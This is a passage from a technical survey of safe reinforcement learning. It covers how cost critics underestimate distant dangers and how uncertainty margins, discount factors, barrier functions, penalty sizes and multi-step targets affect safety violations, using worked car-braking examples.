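Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, report a pattern that fits both explanations. In five simulated navigation tasks with sparse costs, critics underestimated the cost early in training, and the agents exceeded their cost limits during the same period. They conclude that this underestimation, rather than the way the agent explores, is the major bottleneck in such tasks. Their method, COX-Q, combines several critics' predictions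 of the full distribution of costs, and the bias in its cost estimates converged to zero with training. The comparison methods became either too cautious or unstable.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The most common remedy is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Wu and colleagues replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound,

$$Q^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation},$$

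where both are taken over the critics' estimates for that state and action, and $k$ sets the degree of caution. If four critics estimate 7, 9, 10 and 12, the mean is 9.5 and the standard deviation 1.8. With a limit of 10, the action passes on the mean alone, but fails with $k = 0.5$, which gives 10.4. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter rule that takes the highest of four estimates, here 12.

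In Wu and colleagues' method, the bound affects only the policy and the weight on cost. Each critic still learns from its own one-step targets, so the margin doesn't accumulate from state to state the way the original bias does.

They tested the margin's effect by varying $k$. With $k = 0$, the agent had significantly more violations, and on two of the navigation tasks it never settled on a policy within the limit. With a very large $k$, it earned less reward. This is good evidence that the margin helps, but it doesn't prove that underestimation caused the violations. Adding a margin to the estimate is equivalent to lowering the limit, which would make an agent safer even if its critic had no bias.

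The same equivalence explains the loss of reward. If the bound is 3 above the true cost and the limit is 10, the agent rejects every policy with a true cost above 7, including the best permitted one. Wu and colleagues therefore also add a penalty that is stronger when the bound is over the limit and weaker when it is under. This steadies the policy, so new data come from a narrower region, the critics' estimates there move closer together, and the margin shrinks. In their tests, the bound gradually approached the true cost.

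They also tested the full method on a real advertising platform, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. Over four weeks they collected 204.8 million bidding records from 47,244 advertisers and could update the policy only once a week. In the fourth week the violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods, and advertisers paid more than twice as much in total as under the next best. Caution evidently didn't reduce payments much there, but the other methods differed in other ways, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

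Disagreement between critics can't reveal an error that they all share. Wu and colleagues' critics have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their starting weights. On one navigation task with sparse costs, even the upper bound did not exceed the true cost early in training. Gao and colleagues reversed TD3's remedy by using the higher of two estimates. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks.

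A margin also discourages the agent from trying uncertain actions, so it is less likely to learn that some of them are safe. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes ORAC, which explores using a lower confidence bound on cost while keeping a cautious policy for actual use. This exploration can lead to more accidents during training. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues compared ORAC with COX-Q, which limits exploration when the estimated cost is too high, and gave both the same type of critic. While learning to overtake, ORAC had 3,215 collisions and off-road events, and COX-Q had 1,665.

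In 2,000 test runs afterwards, the two collided almost equally often, 97 and 99 times. But ORAC ran out of time before reaching its goal in 887 runs, while COX-Q never ran out of time. Optimistic exploration had made the car more hesitant but no safer. Li and colleagues trained each method only once in this simulator, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### Remembering where the costs were

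Gao and colleagues propose raising the estimate only near places where something has already gone wrong. Their method, MICE, stores the states in which the previous version of the policy incurred a cost. For every new state it finds the ten most similar stored states and adds up their similarities, each of which is

$$\frac{0.001}{l^2 + 0.001},$$

where $l$ is the distance between the two states in a compressed representation. An identical state counts as 1, and one at a distance of 0.1 counts as only 0.09. The square root of the sum, after rescaling, is an extra "intrinsic" cost, which the agent adds to the real cost in the one-step target.

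The agent multiplies the intrinsic cost by a factor that rises when the critic's estimate is below the discounted cost of recent runs and falls when it is above. The factor fades over time so that the estimate can converge to the true cost. Gao and colleagues prove this convergence when the estimates are stored in a table and the agent visits every state and action infinitely often, but they don't prove it for neural networks.

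On eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE had far fewer violations than standard methods, with similar or higher reward. In the four tasks where a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, MICE's cost stayed below 25 throughout training. The gap between estimated and true cost came close to zero. Two other methods, Sauté and Simmer, are designed to avoid all violations, and MICE was as safe as they were on the running tasks while earning more reward.

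Gao and colleagues also replaced the intrinsic cost with fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and there were more violations with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimated cost of safe and dangerous states equally, so it doesn't steer the policy toward the safe ones. This is some evidence that MICE does more than lower the limit. Its main drawback seems to be computing time rather than lost reward, and that time grows with the size of the memory and the amount of training data.

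The memory helps less directly when the danger is many steps away. After a crash, it would contain the state with the car at the wall but not the one with the car at 39 metres, which had no cost and does not resemble the crash state. The extra cost still has to travel back through 34 one-step updates. Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory could instead store states whose expected total cost is above some threshold. That would include the state at 39 metres, but only if the agent already had a good estimate of the danger there.

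### Distrusting unfamiliar actions

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't try an action to see whether its estimate is right. If the critic underestimates the cost of an action missing from the data, the agent may settle on that action and never receive a correction. Designers therefore often raise the cost estimates of unfamiliar actions.

*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes DRCORL, a method that estimates cost cautiously in two ways. While training the critic, it raises the estimated cost of actions the new policy would choose. It then uses an upper confidence bound from several critics to check whether the policy is over its cost limit. It also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so the policy chooses fewer unfamiliar actions.

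*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents FASP, a method that generates artificial examples of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. FASP trains the cost critic to estimate an average cost above a threshold for these actions. It also lowers their estimated reward, so that a high reward estimate can't outweigh the danger.

Both groups compared their methods with CPQ, an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions. The table gives reward and cost on three running tasks from the same benchmark. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst recorded episode and 1 to the best. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

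| Robot | CPQ in the DRCORL tests | DRCORL | CPQ in the FASP tests | FASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 | −1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 / 14.7 | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.39 / 15.31 | 0.81 / 0.20 |

With the ant robot, CPQ stayed within the limit but earned much less reward than the worst episode in its own data. The newer methods were safe on all three tasks and earned far more with the ant, so safety does not have to come with a large loss of reward. However, in one comparison CPQ was safe with the hopper and far over the limit with the half-cheetah, while in the other it was the reverse. This disagreement suggests that the results depend heavily on settings or chance, and that the advantage of the newer methods is less certain than either comparison implies.

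Even within one method, the degree of caution needs tuning. Tao and colleagues varied the danger score above which FASP labels an action unsafe. A lower threshold also gives an earlier warning. With the ant, a threshold of 0.75 gave a reward of 0.89 but a cost of 1.22, over the limit. A threshold of 0.5 gave a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 0.07. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 removed the remaining cost but reduced the reward to 0.

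## Discount factors and safety checks that stop short of the danger

Even without any estimation errors, an agent remains short-sighted if its discount factor is too low or its safety check covers too few steps.

### A large loss far away

Suppose a shortcut earns an agent 10 points now and leads to a loss of 100 points 300 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss counts as $100 \times 0.99^{300}$, or 4.9 points, so the agent takes the shortcut. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the loss counts as 74 points, so the agent avoids it. The agent breaks even when $\gamma^{300} = 0.1$, or $\gamma \approx 0.9924$.

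Discounting is equivalent to ending the episode with a small probability, $1-\gamma$, after each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an episode lasts 100 steps on average and has only a 4.9% chance of lasting until the loss. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value as the probability that the agent stays safe until this random end. For the car braking from 39 metres, that value is 0.28, because the episode has a 72% chance of lasting until the crash.

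### How early an alarm goes off

Some agents use a cost critic to check actions before taking them. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), one policy pursues the task while a critic estimates the discounted probability of a violation after each proposed action. If the estimate is above a threshold, a second policy takes over and tries to return the agent to safety.

With a threshold of 0.1, a violation that is certain to happen and has a cost of 1 sets off the alarm about 22 steps ahead if $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 229 steps ahead if $\gamma = 0.99$. If the violation has only a 20% chance, these distances fall to about 7 and 69 steps. A violation with a chance below 10% never sets off the alarm, however close it is.

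Whether 22 steps are enough depends on speed. A car coasting at 20 m/s covers 44 metres in that time, so the alarm goes off when the car just has the 40 metres it needs to stop before the wall. At 30 m/s the alarm goes off at 66 metres, but the car needs 90 metres to stop. The alarm goes off even later if the critic's estimate is based on full braking. For the car travelling at 20 m/s, that estimate at 39 metres is the 0.03 calculated earlier, so the alarm does not go off although a crash is certain.

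Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both settings for each task, choosing discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. These settings give two to eight steps of warning before a violation that is certain to happen. That can be plenty in their two simplest navigation tasks, where the agent has almost no momentum and can turn away from an obstacle at once. When Thomas and colleagues tuned the same method for four simulated running robots, they tried only discount factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The settings they selected give one to three steps of warning.

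The results don't make clear whether these warnings came early enough. In a task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, the second policy was already in control in at least 95% of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic had predicted those violations and the agent could have called for human help. But they also note that alarms that came too late would produce the same statistic.

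In theory, a threshold of 0 would solve the problem. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, point out that in a deterministic system the discounted cost is 0 if the policy never fails and positive if it ever does. However, a neural network's estimate is never exactly 0. Günster and colleagues reject a zero threshold for this reason and because it would restrict exploration too much. They lower their threshold when recent episodes exceed the permitted cost and raise it when costs are below that limit. Estimation errors still limit how far ahead any threshold can detect danger. If the errors are around 0.02 and $\gamma = 0.9$, they are as large as the discounted cost of a crash that is certain to happen in 37 steps.

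### Rules for the next step

A simpler alarm goes off if the car would hit the wall within 1 second at its present speed. At 20 m/s, it goes off 20 metres from the wall, which is half the distance the car needs to stop. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the wall at 14 m/s.

Many robot controllers use a similar rule based on a control barrier function. This function, $h$, gives each state a safety margin, which is positive while the state is safe and negative after a violation (the opposite sign to the safety signal). A common version of the rule is

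$$h(s') \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The margin may shrink by at most the fraction $\eta$ in one step. If the agent can always find an action that obeys this rule, a positive margin never becomes negative. A safety filter checks each proposed action and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that obeys the rule.

If the margin is the distance to the wall and $\eta = 0.1$, the rule is equivalent to the 1-second alarm, because each step lasts a tenth of a second. At 20 metres, it lets the car coast for 2 metres. At 18 metres, it permits only 1.8 metres, but the car would cover 1.98 even with full braking. No action then satisfies the rule, so the filter has no permitted action to choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* calls one-step constraints myopic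 for a similar reason, as a robot's loss of balance can develop over many steps.

A safety margin can miss danger if it reflects only whether the present state is safe. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is positive only in states that are safe at present. It is valid if, in every state the designer calls safe, some action within the real limits of the brakes or motors satisfies the barrier condition. Kim gives the example of a vehicle that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. Its position does not yet violate the safety constraint, but no real controller could prevent the crash.

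For the car, the solution is to subtract the braking distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest possible braking. At 20 m/s the margin is 1 metre when the car is 41 metres away and $-1$ metre when it is 39 metres away, so the rule forbids coasting from the first state to the second. Full braking leaves the margin exactly unchanged, because the distance and the braking distance fall by the same amount. The car can therefore always obey the rule if it starts with a positive margin. Looking one step ahead is now enough, because the margin already includes everything that braking can achieve later. *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC* (2026) uses the same formula for a robot that has to avoid a round obstacle.

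Choosing a smaller $\eta$ is a poor substitute for a better margin. If the margin is distance alone and $\eta = 0.02$, the car has to start braking at 100 metres, although it needs only 40. At 30 m/s it could stop within 90 metres, but it has to start braking at 150 metres and slow by about 6 m/s every second, which is more than its brakes can manage.

In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) simulated a vehicle with limited acceleration that had to stay between two walls. When no action obeyed the safety rule, they relaxed it. The vehicle could then obey the rule for a short time, but it was already too late to stop, and it still crossed the boundary. They call this intrinsic infeasibility, meaning that the region itself contains unrecoverable states. Subtracting the braking distance removed those states and solved the problem. If a region has no such states and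 only the rule for it is badly chosen, adjusting the rule can be enough.

A larger margin, as measured by a barrier function, does not necessarily mean a safer state. Lin and colleagues prove that one can change a valid barrier function's values at any finite number of states inside the safe region and still have a valid function for the same region. Rewarding an agent for a larger margin may therefore reward it for moving closer to the boundary.

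Checking distance alone is enough for machines that can stop instantly, provided the obstacles don't move. If they do, standing still may not prevent a collision. Kim's examples of machines that can stop instantly are a point whose velocity the controller sets directly and a robot arm modelled in the same way. Successful demonstrations on such systems are weak evidence that a method will work for vehicles with momentum.

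Most robots have no simple formula for braking distance. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a method that instead uses a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt. A state is acceptable if the manoeuvre would take the system from it to a known safe set without a violation on the way. The controller checks this at regular points along the predicted path, which requires a model of the system. The receding-horizon method keeps the one-step rule but uses a learned prediction of survival over many steps as its margin.

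### How large a penalty has to be

In the shortcut example, the designer could keep $\gamma$ at 0.99 and increase the loss instead. The agent would avoid the shortcut if the loss were more than about 204 points. Thomas and colleagues derive a general condition of this kind for agents that receive safety violations as penalties in the reward.

They assume a deterministic system in which every unrecoverable state leads to a violation within $H^*$ steps, whatever the agent does. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state forever and receives $-C$ at every step. The best possible policy then always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one if

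$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The proof compares the best result of an unsafe action with the worst result of a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ forever, which has a discounted total of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The condition on $C$ makes the first total smaller than the second.

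With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 40$, as for the car at 20 m/s, $C$ must be greater than 0.49. Because the agent incurs this penalty at every step forever, it is equivalent to a single penalty of $C/(1-\gamma)$, or about 49, on entering the unsafe state. The table gives the value this single penalty must exceed in other cases.

| Steps within which failure must follow | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
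|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 40 | 667 | 49 | 41 |
| 300 | 530 trillion | 1,939 | 350 |

With almost no discounting, the penalty only has to outweigh the points the agent could collect before the crash, at most one per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 300 steps, the penalty has to be so large that no neural network could learn it alongside rewards between 0 and 1.

Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result for a penalty that the agent incurs once. If the time to failure has an upper limit, some finite penalty is enough, and the penalty needed grows exponentially with the ratio of that time to the agent's time horizon. In theory a larger penalty does no harm, because an optimal policy that starts in a recoverable state never incurs it, but in practice a huge penalty can discourage exploration and make learning numerically unstable. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the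 smallest sufficient penalty to work best. Thomas and colleagues also found that a larger $C$ led to fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

Both results are about optimal policies in deterministic systems. If outcomes are partly random, even the best policy may sometimes fail. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a penalty threshold above which the optimal policy minimizes the probability of failure. This threshold depends on how long the agent may take to cross the environment and how much its actions influence the outcome.

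A penalty is less suitable if the designer is willing to accept some risk. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, the agent is allowed to take a risky action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the permitted mixture.

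### Violations that shorten the future

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no separate penalty. At each step, the method calculates a continuation factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is 1 if there is no violation and smaller for worse violations. In the experiments, $\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $\lambda$ sets the strictness (it is unrelated to the $\lambda$ used for multi-step targets). The agent replaces the reward $r$ with $\alpha r$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma\alpha$, so a violation reduces both the current reward and the weight of all later rewards.

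For example, an agent that earns 1 point per step with $\gamma = 0.99$ has a future worth 100 points. A violation now with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces this to 50. The effective penalty grows with the reward at stake, so the designer doesn't have to choose its size but must still set $\lambda$. If we treat discounting as a random chance that the episode ends at each step, each violation adds a further chance that it ends immediately. The method can also require a minimum probability of surviving until the random end.

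This does not make the agent more far-sighted, since the modified discount factor is never larger than the original. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a violation 300 steps away lowers the present state's value by only 2.5 points out of 100. The method also needs non-negative rewards. If the agent lost 1 point at every step, a violation would halve its future losses and become attractive. Milosevic and colleagues therefore add a constant to the reward in tasks where it can be negative.

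A constraint on survival also can't, in general, replace a limit on total cost. Suppose 10% of a policy's episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have none. If the cost of the bad episodes rises to 1,000, the average cost rises from 10 to 100. With $\lambda = 0.2$, however, the overall chance of survival stays at about 90%, because the chance of surviving a bad episode was already close to zero.

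The method did well in a task that suits it, in which simulated humans had to walk within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footstep. With the most detailed body, which has 90 muscles, the best walking pattern matched human movement 62.9% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a specialised method, and took 21 million steps to reach instead of 90 million. Results were mixed on a set of navigation and running tasks with limits on total cost. In one, where a car had to reach buttons, Milosevic and colleagues report that a version with fixed $\lambda$ either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward. These experiments did not isolate the effect of distant dangers, so they provide little evidence about short-sightedness.

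### Why the discount factor is not simply 1

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would make a distant crash count in full, but the Bellman equation might then have more than one solution. For example, a robot might circle safely forever through the same few states. Its true cost is 0, but with $\gamma = 1$ the equation only requires all these states to have the same value. If the estimates all start at 0.5, no update will correct them. A $\gamma$ below 1 makes such errors shrink with every round of updates and keeps the total cost finite.

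These problems disappear if every episode is certain to end, as in the corridor example. In Recovery RL, where an episode stops at the first violation, the critic's true value with $\gamma = 1$ would be the probability that a violation ever occurs. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids the need for discounting by calculating worst-moment values backwards from a fixed final step.

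Even where a discount factor of 1 is possible, learning takes longer as the factor approaches 1. If the agent updates all states together, the worst-case error falls to 1% of its starting value after 44 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$, 459 rounds with 0.99 and 4,603 rounds with 0.999. A constant bias also accumulates over more steps.

Random costs also add more noise as the discount factor rises. If the costs of different steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the observed discounted total is 2.3 times that of a single step with $\gamma = 0.9$, 7.1 times with 0.99 and 22 times with 0.999. This noise makes the effect of one action harder to detect.

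A high discount factor can also make an alarm less useful. Early in training, a poor policy may eventually crash from almost anywhere. With $\gamma = 1$, nearly every state would have a value close to 1, and the alarm would go off all the time. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in their navigation tasks, where raising the discount factor spread high risk estimates further from the obstacles until it was difficult to tell safe states from unsafe ones. Recovery RL uses separate discount factors for reward and risk, so a designer can adjust the warning distance without changing how far ahead the agent plans its task.

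## Multi-step returns, their variance and their dependence on old data

With a discount factor near 1, a one-step critic needs many backups to learn about a distant danger, and small errors add up over those backups. Each backup covers more steps if its target includes more of what the agent observed.

### Targets that cover several steps

The n-step target for the state at step $t$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = c_t + \gamma c_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} c_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}).$$

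With $n = 1$ this is the one-step target. If the $n$ steps reach the end of the episode, the last term drops out and the target becomes the Monte Carlo target.

In the corridor example, information about a cost 20 steps away takes 20 backups to arrive with one-step targets but only 4 with $n = 5$. The coin-toss formula still applies, with 4 heads in place of 20, so the estimate gets halfway to its true value after 37 episodes instead of 197. For the car at 39 metres, the information takes 7 backups, and the estimate gets halfway after 67 crashes instead of 337.

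### Averaging over all lengths

The $\lambda$-return is a weighted average of the n-step targets of every length. If $D$ steps remain in the episode, it is

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{D-1}\lambda^{n-1}G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{D-1}G_t^{(D)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the one-step target has a weight of 0.1, the two-step target 0.09 and the three-step target 0.081. The Monte Carlo target has whatever weight is left. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the one-step target, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo target. In a long episode, the average target length is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 10 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$. The agent can calculate the whole average in one pass from the end of the episode:

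$$G_t^{\lambda} = c_t + \gamma\left[(1-\lambda)V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda G_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right].$$

After the first crash in the corridor, when every estimate is still 0, this target is $0.9^{19}$, or 0.14, for the state 20 steps from the cost. The 5-step target for that state is 0.

*A finite-sample analysis of multi-step temporal difference estimates* (Duan and Wainwright, 2023) uses an effective discount factor to describe how much each kind of target relies on the critic. This factor is $\gamma^n$ for an n-step target and $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ for the $\lambda$-return. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the $\lambda$-return's factor is 0.908, close to the 0.904 of a ten-step target. A constant bias per backup then accumulates to about 11 times its size, compared with 100 times for a one-step target. The critic still learns costs discounted at 0.99 per step, so longer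 targets speed up learning but can't make up for a discount factor that is too low.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains cost critics on $\lambda$-returns and uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target. Taking the lower estimate worsens the underestimation described earlier. A larger $\lambda$ would weaken this effect because the target would depend less on the estimates.

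### Deciding which action was at fault

Many agents have a separate policy network, which they train with policy gradients. This means raising the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic predicted and lowering the probability of those that turned out worse. The difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) calculates it as the $\lambda$-return minus $V(s_t)$, which is the same as a fading sum of temporal-difference errors:

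$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the one-step target minus $V(s_t)$. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that with $\lambda = 1$ all the estimates except $V(s_t)$ cancel, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. GAE is the usual choice in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

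For costs, a positive advantage means an action was more dangerous than expected. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for groups of agents with shared safety limits, applies GAE to costs with a separate decay parameter. It sets the cost discount factor to 1, so delay doesn't reduce the cost of a violation.

Suppose the car coasts from 41 metres to 39, then brakes fully and crashes on the 35th step. With an accurate critic for full braking, the estimate jumps from 0 to 0.72 on the first step, so coasting has an advantage of 0.71. All later errors are 0, because braking was the best action still available.

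With an untrained critic that outputs 0 everywhere, the only nonzero TD error is at the crash. For $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, coasting has a cost advantage of 0.12, while the last braking action before impact has a cost advantage of 1. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 increases coasting's cost advantage to 0.71, but the braking actions still look worse. A longer target lets the crash affect the estimate for the earlier mistake, but the agent needs an accurate critic or many varied episodes to distinguish the mistake from the actions that followed.

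### Bias and variance

If the critic's estimate for the state after n steps is wrong by $e$, the target is wrong by $\gamma^n e$. The critic's error therefore matters less as n grows. The observed costs, however, bring in noise. If costs at different steps vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of their discounted total is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{2(n-1)}\right),$$

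which is close to $n\sigma^2$ for small n. The table gives both effects for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 1$.

| Steps observed | Share of the critic's error left in the target | Standard deviation of the observed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 6.6 |
| All of a very long episode | 0.00 | 7.1 |

The best target length increases with the amount of data the agent has, because averaging over more targets reduces noise but not the critic's bias. If all the critic's estimates are too low by 5, a single one-step target has a mean squared error of about 25, and a single Monte Carlo target about 50. When the agent averages ten targets for the same state, the error stays at about 25 for one-step targets but falls to about 5 for Monte Carlo targets.

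By contrast, when the only cost is a 0 or 1 at the end of an episode, the undiscounted total has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, however long the episode is. The noise increases once the target is long enough to include the event that decides the outcome. In the earlier example of the car on ice, targets that stop at the icy state and use the critic's estimate there need only about one eleventh as many episodes as targets that include the crash.

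In general, if a fraction $p$ of episodes ends in failure, a Monte Carlo estimate from $N$ episodes has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

For an error of 10%, $N$ is 9,900 when $p = 0.01$, as in the ice example, and 99,900 when $p = 0.001$. With only 100 episodes and a 1% failure rate, there is a 37% chance that the agent sees no failures. The average of its Monte Carlo targets is then exactly 0, so noise in small samples can also make the agent underestimate the risk.

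However, longer targets do not always make the final estimate noisier. Duan and Wainwright studied critics that are weighted sums of fixed features and learn from one long recording of the policy they evaluate. In their error bound, the part caused by random outcomes is the same for every target length. One possible explanation is that a one-step target adds less noise, but the critic reuses its noisy estimates over more backups.

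They also simulated targets of 1, 5 and 10 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$. All three were about equally accurate if the features could represent the true values or if the starting state soon stopped affecting which states the system visited. When neither was true, longer targets were much more accurate. The bound requires plenty of data and concerns the average squared error over the states the system normally visits, so it gives little information about rare failures. It also does not cover data collected under a different policy.

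### Records of a policy that has changed

One-step targets can reuse old records. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a multi-step target also includes the results of later recorded actions, which the current policy might not take.

A multi-step target computed from old data can make a safe state look dangerous. Suppose an early version of the agent coasted at 60 metres and kept coasting until it hit the wall on the 30th step. A 30-step target from that record is $0.99^{29}$, or about 0.75. The current policy would brake at 58 metres and stop with 18 metres to spare, so the true cost of coasting for one step is 0.

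Old records can also make a dangerous state look safe. Suppose a cautious early policy coasted from 50 metres to 48, then braked fully and stopped 8 metres from the wall. A target that covers the whole manoeuvre is 0. If the current policy would coast to 36 metres before braking, it would crash on the 35th step, and the true value would be 0.71. Policies can become bolder during training because the weight on cost falls whenever the estimated cost is below its limit.

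For rewards, the bias often makes estimates too low, since the recorded actions tend to be worse than those the improved policy would choose. For costs, the direction depends on whether the policy has become safer or riskier since the recording. This is why Günster and colleagues' separate buffer of old failures works well with one-step targets. With long stretches from that buffer, the agent's cost estimates would keep including mistakes it no longer makes.

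PPO largely avoids this bias by collecting new episodes for each round of training, which is a drawback when every episode carries a risk of damage. Other methods accept the bias. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* trains critics on stored stretches of experience without correction and notes that the bias depends on how old the stretches are.

### Weighting records by how likely they are now

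An importance weight corrects for the change of policy. It is the probability of the later recorded actions under the current policy divided by their probability under the old one. Multiplying the observed results by these weights makes the target right on average, but can make it very noisy.

Suppose the old policy braked half the time and the current one brakes 90% of the time. Each recorded braking action multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each coasting action multiplies it by 0.2. After 20 actions, the average weight is still 1, but its variance is about 20,000. A few records with very large weights largely determine the estimate.

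Retrace, a method from 2016, limits this noise by capping each action's ratio at 1. In the example, braking now leaves the weight unchanged and coasting still multiplies it by 0.2, so the weight shrinks by an average factor of 0.6 per step. The average weight is 0.08 after five actions and 0.00004 after 20. The cap therefore removes the noise along with nearly all the direct information about a crash 20 steps away.

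Han, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, compare the values that multi-step methods converge to when the old and current policies stay fixed. Retrace converges to the correct values for the current policy. An uncorrected n-step method generally converges to values that depend on the old policy. Peng's Q($\lambda$), which uses $\lambda$-returns without correction, converges to the values of a mixture of the two policies.

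MINT, the paper's own method, randomly extends the target or stops after each step. It is more likely to continue if the current policy is much less likely than the old one to choose the recorded action, and it stops if the current policy is at least as likely to choose it. On five simulated robot tasks, MINT had the best overall score. Retrace matched it on one task and did worse on the other four, while the two uncorrected methods often did worse than one-step learning.

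These results were for rewards, and MINT's stopping rule seems less suitable for distant dangers. If the current policy produced the recorded data, every target has only one step. After a new crash, higher danger estimates would therefore spread back to earlier states as slowly as in the corridor example. Han and colleagues' proof of convergence also requires either that the two policies be similar enough or that the extended targets be short enough.

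Importance weights are less useful in Q-learning, where the target is computed as if the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Any other action then has a probability of 0, so the weight becomes 0 at the first exploratory action. Daley (2026), in *Gated Q-learning*, notes that Retrace and similar methods then reduce to a rule that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, which ends the target at that action. If an agent explores on 10% of its steps, only about 12% of 20-step stretches contain no exploratory action.

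Daley proposes a compromise in which each exploratory action reduces the weight of later results by a chosen factor instead of setting it to 0. In a 19-state random walk, intermediate factors led to faster early learning than either Watkins's rule or no correction. Some bias remains, so the estimates do not converge exactly to the best achievable values.

### Evaluating blocks of actions

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, change what the critic estimates. Their critic takes a block of $h$ actions as input, and its target is

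$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1}r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h Q(s_{t+h}, \text{next block}).$$

The right-hand side looks like an n-step target, but the critic now evaluates the later recorded actions as well. If the car coasted for ten steps, the record is evidence about coasting for ten steps, whatever the current policy would do halfway through. Li and colleagues describe this as an unbiased target that still carries values back $h$ steps at a time. It also reduces the factor by which errors accumulate to the $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ mentioned earlier.

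The agent then also has to act in blocks, which is a serious drawback for safety. If a block of ten actions lasts one second, a car that has just started a block of coasting at 20 m/s will travel nearly 20 metres before it can respond to a pedestrian.

Records from a driver who could react may also mislead the critic. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1% of cases and the recorded driver always brakes in time. Every record of ten coasting actions then comes from a clear road, so the critic learns that coasting for ten steps is perfectly safe. An agent that commits to coasting for ten steps would hit the pedestrian in that 1% of cases. The target is unbiased if the system is deterministic or if the recorded driver also committed to each block of actions in advance.

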